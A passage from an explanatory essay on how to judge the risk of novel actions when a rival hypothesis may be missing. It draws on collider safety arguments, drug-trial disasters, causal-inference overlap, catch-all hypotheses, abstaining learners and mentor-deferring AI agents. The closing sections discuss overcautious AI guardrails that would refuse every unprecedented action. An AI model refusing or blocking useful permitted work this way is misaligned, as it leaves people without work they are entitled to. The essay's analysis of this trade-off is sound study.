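The physicists calculated only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if their argument is sound. Their argument has about 30 steps, and if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that estimates a risk at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand if it were flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million.

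In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier figure.

Ord and colleagues are right that nobody should take a figure like 2 in a billion at face value. But their result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and they acknowledge how little anyone knows about that number. The correction by Tegmark and Bostrom shows that a safety argument can contain a flaw without the danger being greater than estimated.

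Ord and colleagues think several independent arguments are the best protection, and they praise a 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider in which each argument covers the case where the previous one fails. The study first argues that such black holes would quickly decay. If they did not, those made by cosmic rays would still carry an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped them and they would already have damaged it. If that too were wrong, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, but astronomers can see that these stars have survived.

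### Staged trials and TGN1412

When no natural experiment exists, people can begin with a small version of the action and increase it only if nothing goes wrong, as drug developers routinely do. Like a natural experiment, a staged trial can reveal a danger that nobody anticipated, but only if the danger appears at a stage that does little harm.

The trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells, failed at the first dose. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that on 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London each received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and two others received a placebo. The six men's immune systems released large amounts of cytokines, the signalling molecules that drive inflammation. Severe headaches began after about an hour, and within 16 hours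 all six were critically ill, with lung and kidney damage. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

The dose had seemed very small because monkeys had tolerated 500 times as much, 50 milligrams per kilogram. Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues (2016), several of whom worked for the company that later took over the drug, explain why the monkey tests did not reveal the danger. The dangerous cytokines come from a type of memory T cell. In humans these cells carry CD28, the molecule the antibody binds to, but in the monkeys they had largely lost it.

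| Hypothesis | High dose in monkeys | Low dose in humans |
|---|---|---|
| The antibody does not trigger a dangerous release of cytokines | Safe | Safe |
| It does so wherever memory T cells carry CD28 | Safe | Dangerous |

Testing more monkeys or giving them larger doses would not have separated these hypotheses. One five-hundredth of a dose that is safe for monkeys is small for humans only if humans respond roughly as monkeys do, which the trial was meant to test.

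There were some signs of danger. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that cytokine levels rose moderately in the treated monkeys and that the company's own brochure mentioned a possible cytokine release. The rival hypothesis was therefore partly known, but the investigators gave it too little weight.

Testing human cells in a dish would have been safer, but even that test can fail to separate two hypotheses if the cells are in the wrong state. The usual version also gave no warning. Human blood cells in an ordinary culture do not release cytokines in response to the dissolved antibody, because T cells in the bloodstream temporarily lose some of their ability to respond. Tyrsin and colleagues describe how researchers later restored this ability by keeping the cells tightly packed for two days. The cells then reacted to the antibody, which let researchers measure which doses were dangerous.

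The harm was much worse because the investigators started a new infusion every ten minutes, so they had treated almost everyone before the first man could show symptoms. Attarwala reports that the first volunteer was already unwell when the last received his infusion. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British expert group under Gordon Duff later recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person and waiting for any reaction. This could have spared the other five volunteers, though it would not have protected the first.

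According to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*, the group also recommended that investigators choose the first dose by starting from the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans, rather than the largest dose that does not harm animals. When researchers tried the antibody again under a new name, they began with a dose 1,000 times smaller than in 2006 and gradually raised it 70-fold. None of the volunteers had a dangerous release of cytokines, and at the highest doses the drug appeared to activate protective T cells, as intended.

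Waiting between stages helps only if the harm appears during the wait. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. In a pilot study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and the initial examination found no sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients became severely ill. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received new livers. All seven had already taken a harmful amount by the time the first patient's liver failed.

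### Opening both valves

At the plant, the most direct way to test S against R is to open both valves. Under R, the pipe has a one in ten chance of holding, so one safe opening does not rule R out. If S starts at 95 percent and R at 5 percent, the probabilities change as follows.

| Safe joint openings so far | Probability of R | Risk of a burst at the next joint opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.6% |
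| 1 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.15% |

Two safe openings reduce the probability of R by a factor of about 100, but nearly all of the danger comes from the first opening. The plant's operators can learn from the later tests at little risk only because they have already taken the 4.6 percent risk they wanted to avoid.

The plant could first test a short length of the same pipe behind a blast wall. Suppose that if R is true, there is a 20 percent chance that this rig is too small to reproduce the reaction. Two safe tests would lower the probability of R to about 1.1 percent, and the risk of the first real opening from 4.6 percent to about 1.1 percent. Ten safe tests would lower that risk only to about 1.0 percent, because if the rig is too small, every test will be safe even if R is true.

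## How should one decide when a rival may still be missing?

A test rig helps only if somebody has thought of R. Suppose nobody at the plant has. S fits the log, no search has found a rival, and the engineers won't open both valves just to see what happens. They still have to decide how far to trust S's estimate that the risk is 0.1 percent.

### Is the action within experience?

The engineers could start by asking whether the log covers anything like the proposed action. Statisticians call this condition overlap, or positivity. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, define it through the propensity score

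e(X) = P(T = 1 | X)

where X stands for the recorded features of a case and T is 1 if somebody took the action. Overlap holds if the score lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of case, so that each kind can turn up both with the action and without it. Let the action be opening valve B, and let X record whether valve A is open. When A is open the score is 0, because nobody has ever opened B as well, so overlap fails.

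A score barely above 0 is nearly as bad, because the estimate depends on a handful of records. Analysts therefore often assume strict overlap, which keeps the score between η and 1 − η for some fixed η, such as 0.1. They can test this assumption by training a classifier to predict the action from the features. If strict overlap holds, no classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time, so one that is right 98 percent of the time rules out strict overlap with an η of 0.1. A less accurate classifier doesn't prove that strict overlap holds, because a small group of cases with a score of 0 hardly affects average accuracy.

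A common remedy is trimming, where the analyst drops cases with extreme scores and answers the question for the rest. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of cases left is at most (1 − accuracy)/η, where accuracy is that of the best possible classifier. With 98 percent accuracy and an η of 0.1, at most a fifth of the cases remain. Trimming doesn't help with a novel action, because it removes the case the engineers are asking about.

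Recording more features makes overlap harder to achieve. A longer list is less likely to omit a common cause, but it also predicts more accurately who gets the action. Suppose half of all cases get the action, η is 0.1, and the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. D'Amour and colleagues' main theorem then limits the average gap between the groups' means to 0.27 with 100 features and 0.027 with 10,000. Few real data sets with that many independent features would be so well balanced unless somebody had assigned the action by lottery.

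Whether an action counts as new therefore depends on how the engineers describe it.

| Features used to describe an action | Has the plant done anything like opening both valves? | Has it done anything like opening A on a public holiday? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an operator opens something | Yes | Yes |
| Peak pressure in the pipe | Yes, if the pipe has been at that pressure before | Yes |
| Which valves are open | No | Yes |
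| Which valves are open, and the kind of day | No | No |

The third description gives the answers an engineer would want, but an engineer who picks it has already judged that valves can interact and that holidays don't matter. D'Amour and colleagues show that overlap in a summary of the features is enough if the outcome depends on the features only through that summary. Under S, a summary can leave out whether two valves are open together because it doesn't affect the outcome, but under R the summary has to include it. Choosing the description still requires less knowledge than searching for R, because the engineers only have to suspect that the valves might interact, without knowing how.

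Measuring similarity by distance has the same problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that treats a situation as familiar if it is close to one the agent has already learned about. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding would place them far apart, so whoever supplied the distances would have to know about the jump.

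### Reserving probability for what nobody has listed

The engineers could admit that their list of hypotheses is incomplete instead of classifying the action. The statistician George Barnard made this point in a discussion published in 1962, which *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints. The probabilities of a set of hypotheses sum to one only if the set contains every possibility, and Barnard thought that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain some data.

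The usual solution is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the listed hypotheses is true. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, the discovery of a new disease adds an explicit hypothesis about the cause of patients' symptoms and shrinks the catch-all. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) turns this into a formal rule. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, the old catch-all splits into that hypothesis and a new catch-all, and the ratios between the probabilities of the older hypotheses stay the same.

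The running example is a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant. The inspector expects 1 percent of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes precautions and 20 percent if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive, and the inspector wonders whether the test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would make five positives certain, while even a kitchen without precautions would produce them only about 0.03 percent of the time. If the inspector gives contamination a prior of 0.1 percent and splits the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, the five old results raise its probability to about 86 percent.

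R would gain no probability in this way. The inspector had a warning that a hypothesis might be missing, because the results were very improbable under both listed ones. There is no such warning in the valve log, which is just what S predicts. If somebody proposed R, it would receive some of the catch-all's probability, and the log would not change that amount.

Before anyone proposes R, the catch-all can't supply a forecast. Wenmackers and Romeijn define it as the set of all probability functions that no listed hypothesis covers, and say it has no other content. Some of those functions make a burst certain when both valves open and others make it impossible. If the plant reserves 2 percent for the catch-all and assumes the worst, the risk is

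0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent before. On the most favourable assumption it stays at 0.1 percent.

That is a reasonable way to express doubt, but it applies equally to every novel action. The worst-case risk of opening A on a public holiday also rises to 2.1 percent if the plant counts that as novel, so the reserve doesn't help the engineers tell which of the two actions is more dangerous. Strictly, the worst case covers familiar actions too, because the catch-all includes hypotheses under which the pipe bursts the next time anyone opens A. To exempt familiar actions, the plant has to decide which ones count as familiar, so it must again choose which features matter.

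The size of the reserve is also hard to justify. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no number. John Earman later described it as a well from which new theories draw their initial probability, and worried that later theories would get less and less. If the reserve started at 2 percent and each new theory took half of what remained, the tenth would start at 0.002 percent. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by using sets of probability functions instead of a single one, but a guardrail that compares a risk with a threshold needs a number or a range.

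A plant could estimate the chance that a novel action will cause an unforeseen accident by counting how often past ones did. After about 150 novel actions without such an accident, a rate above 2 percent would be hard to believe, because at that rate the chance of such a clean record is only about 5 percent. This estimate treats the next novel action as typical, which may be badly wrong if the earlier ones were small schedule changes and the next one mixes two chemicals.

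Splitting the catch-all has another drawback. Sterkenburg and de Heide showed in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal loses the classical guarantee that a Bayesian's forecasts eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. Convergence can fail if the reasoner keeps adding false hypotheses, each tailored to the data so far. Their repair gives a new hypothesis the same probability for old data that the reasoner had already assigned, so fitting those data doesn't count in its favor. The inspector would then have to run another test before blaming the strips. The repair makes no difference to R, which never had an advantage on the old data.

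### Learners that may decline to answer

A system that can't predict an action's outcome could decline to judge the action. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets strict rules for such a learner. For each input, it must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know", after which it observes the true answer, perhaps with noise. A single inaccurate answer counts as failure, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" replies must also be limited.

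A simple general method is to keep every hypothesis that fits the data, answer when they all agree, and abstain when any two disagree. Without noise, seeing the outcome after each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with |H| hypotheses abstains at most |H| − 1 times. For example, suppose one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. Ten patrons can form 1,024 possible groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles. After at most 89 abstentions, the learner can predict the result even for groups that have never been in the bar together.

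The learner succeeds with untried combinations because it knows that the bar has exactly one instigator and one peacemaker. Li and colleagues assume that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, and the learner's decision at the plant depends on that assumption. If S predicts that the pipe holds with both valves open and R predicts that it bursts, a learner that considers both hypotheses declines to judge opening both valves, but one that considers only S approves it.

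Even with the right class, a learner can abstain too often to be practical. Li and colleagues point out that some rules are exponentially harder to learn when no mistakes are allowed, including rules of the form "the pipe bursts if valves 3, 7 and 12 are all open". With 40 valves, a learner that guesses "no burst" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong can need to abstain on the order of a million times. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that are allowed a few mistakes so that they abstain less often. That trade is reasonable for a spam filter, but at the plant each mistake would mean a burst pipe.

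*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement that the learner eventually sees the answers. Its algorithm, Rejectron, gets labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which may come from anywhere, including an adversary who knows how the algorithm works.

1. Fit a classifier h to the training examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
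3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier remains, then use h on whatever is left.

Rejectron searches directly for rivals. With high probability, its error rate on the new inputs plus its rejection rate on ordinary ones is at most about √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d measures how flexible the class is. If d is 10 and n is 100,000, that is about 1 percent, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the test inputs were of the same kind as the training inputs, ordinary learning would achieve about d/n, or 0.01 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the √(d/n) rate is unavoidable when the new inputs can be arbitrary.

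The guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and stays the same between training and use. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a class whose best member is wrong on up to a known share η of the inputs in training and in use. They show that no method can guarantee a rate of errors and rejections below roughly √η. If η is 1 percent, that rate could therefore be about 10 percent.

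Rejectron's guarantee is also about the rate of errors. If a batch of 1,000 proposed actions contains one double opening, and a rival disagrees only about that action, Rejectron may let the action through because the rival doesn't disagree on "many" inputs. That one error would still satisfy a 1 percent bound.

No comparable limit exists on how many new inputs the learner rejects. Goldwasser and colleagues give a relative limit: the rejection rate on ordinary inputs plus the statistical distance between ordinary and new inputs. If the two have nothing in common, the learner can reject everything and stay within that limit. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) instead assigns a loss of α to each abstention. If an adversary replaces a share γ of the test inputs, the total loss is at most γα plus a small term that shrinks with more data. If 5 percent of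 inputs are replaced and an abstention counts as a tenth of an error, γα is 0.5 percent.

Newer work removes the need for a batch. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), inputs arrive one at a time, and an abstention counts as an error only if the adversary left that input alone. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) considers learners that get only partial feedback on their answers, and aims to control the share of wrong answers among those they choose to give. The 2026 paper's scoring doesn't penalize refusing a strange input. That makes sense for attacks on a filter, but a guardrail judged this way could refuse every useful new action without lowering its score.

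### Asking a mentor

Someone has to decide about the actions the system declines. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that passes such decisions to a mentor, who could be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models. It defers to the mentor if its worst-case reward is zero under every policy, or if the mentor's policy looks sufficiently better. The set of models it keeps resembles the credible set in the guardrail of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues.

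Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as both valves being open. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c<sub>E</sub> w(μ))

the agent never brings about E for the first time by its own choice. Here μ is the true model of the world and w(μ) is its prior. The proof uses a second model, μ<sub>E</sub>, which is identical to μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c<sub>E</sub> is the prior of μ<sub>E</sub> divided by that of μ. The two models give the past the same probability, so no data gathered before E can change this ratio. If β is high enough, μ<sub>E</sub> stays among the models the agent consults, and under that model causing E is worthless.

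Cohen and Hutter make clever use of observational equivalence, which has been an obstacle everywhere else. Their class of models is broad enough that, for every event simple enough to check, each model has a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts disaster. At the plant, S has a twin that predicts disaster once both valves are open. If the twin starts with 2^-10 times the probability of S, it keeps about 0.1 percent of the probability, so if β is above roughly 0.999, the agent leaves it to the mentor to open both valves. The agent does this even if R is missing, because the twin's definition involves only the two valves, not how the flows react.

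This makes the agent extremely cautious. An equally short twin exists for opening A on a public holiday, so the mentor has to be the first to do that as well. The theorem requires even more caution. If the true model has a prior of 1 percent, the twin is ten bits behind it, and the designer accepts a 5 percent chance of failure, β has to be about 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could watch the mentor for a while before taking over, which could raise the probability of the true model. That helps with most false models, but if R is true, watching single openings would never raise its probability relative to that of S.

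The paper states other limitations. The agent requires far too much computation except with very simple models, and the true model must be in the class. The performance results hold only in the limit, where the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of asking falls to zero. The theorem also exempts anything the mentor does, so an operator who has never thought of R could open both valves when the agent asks and burst the pipe without violating the guarantee.

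The closest recent successor, by Plaut and colleagues, has bounds for a finite number of steps. Their agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. A situation is familiar if the agent has seen the mentor take the same action in a situation within a distance of T<sup>−1/(n+1)</sup>, where T is the number of steps and n the number of features. Suppose the only feature is whether valve A is open, coded as 1 or 0. Over 1,000 steps the limit is about 0.03, and the open and closed states are 1 apart, so an agent that has seen the mentor open B only with A closed will ask before opening B with A open.

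They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero, even when some errors are permanent. But the share falls very slowly if there are many features. Their bound on it is proportional to T<sup>−1/(2n+2)</sup>, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features. Ignoring constant factors, this gives the following values after a million steps.

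| Number of features | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They suggest that starting from existing records would let the agent ask fewer questions. The agent must also measure distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has built. They have no version yet for an agent without a mentor, though they hope such an agent could learn from bad but survivable experiences, as people become careful about food after food poisoning.

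### Actions that people can undo

A missing hypothesis does less damage if people can undo the action. Plaut and colleagues explain that nearly all the standard guarantees in learning theory assume an agent can recover from any error, so it can safely try everything. Some measures of success make this assumption hard to see because they compare the agent only with what it can still achieve from its present position. An agent in a permanently bad state then counts as a success, because no action there is better than any other.

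Plaut and colleagues show why some assumption is necessary with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell in advance which is which. Trying one to find out doesn't help, because neither choice can be undone. They acknowledge that their own method avoids the problem only by relying on a mentor who already knows the right action.

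The claim that an action can be reversed is itself a forecast, and a model's forecast of this can be wrong for the same reason that its forecast of harm is wrong. Under S, opening both valves is reversible because the operator can close them again. Under R, the pipe may burst before anyone reaches the handle, and closing the valves would not restore the plant. The fialuridine trial failed in the same way, since stopping the drug could not help patients who had already taken a harmful amount.

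Limiting an action's reach is usually more dependable. Operators who clear everyone from the area around a pipe don't need to know why it might burst, only how far the damage could spread. Suppose a burst would do 100 units of damage with people nearby and 1 unit with the area empty. At the 2.1 percent risk that includes the reserve, clearing the area cuts the expected damage from 2.1 units to 0.021. If the precaution fails in one burst out of twenty, the expected damage is still only about 0.12 units.

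That calculation assumes that the precaution is no more likely to fail when the surprise is large, but a missing hypothesis can make the forecasts of both the outcome and the precaution's effect wrong. At Bravo, Ogle's wide safety distances for aircraft may have saved lives, but the decision not to evacuate the nearby atolls relied on a wrong forecast of how far the fallout would reach. Basing distances on the worst physically possible release is safer than basing them on the last test, because it requires fewer assumptions about the mechanism.

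### Does this much caution forbid useful novelty?

Every useful technique was new once, and any action is unprecedented if described in enough detail. A guardrail that blocked all unprecedented actions would prevent accidents mostly because little work would get done. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism, always planning for the worst possible outcome, did more harm than good.

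They answer that their own agent's pessimism is "not crippling", because it ends up performing at least as well as its mentor and can do better. In their example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. But the mentor already takes both actions, so the example shows that a cautious agent can choose well among familiar options. It doesn't address the worry about novelty, and another of their results strengthens that worry. With enough pessimism, the agent will probably never do anything the mentor would never do, so new ideas would have to come from the mentor.

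The degree of caution should depend on what is at stake. Suppose a new action gains 1 unit if it goes well and has a 2 percent chance of an accident that loses L units. On average it is worth taking if 0.98 is more than 0.02 × L, so L must be below 49. The possible loss is far below that for a baker trying a new recipe, and probably far above it for a plant that opens both valves beside a crowd. Clearing the area first can bring the loss back below 49, so precautions can sometimes make a new action acceptable. The estimate of L has to include harm that can't be repaired, and the 2 percent is no more reliable than the reserve it came from.

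Caution can also be the more dangerous choice. If pressure is building up elsewhere in the plant and leaving the valves closed carries a 5 percent risk of a burst, opening both is safer at 2.1 percent, even with the reserve included. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 1 percent would block the opening. A guardrail that compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting, as LawZero's design does, would allow it.
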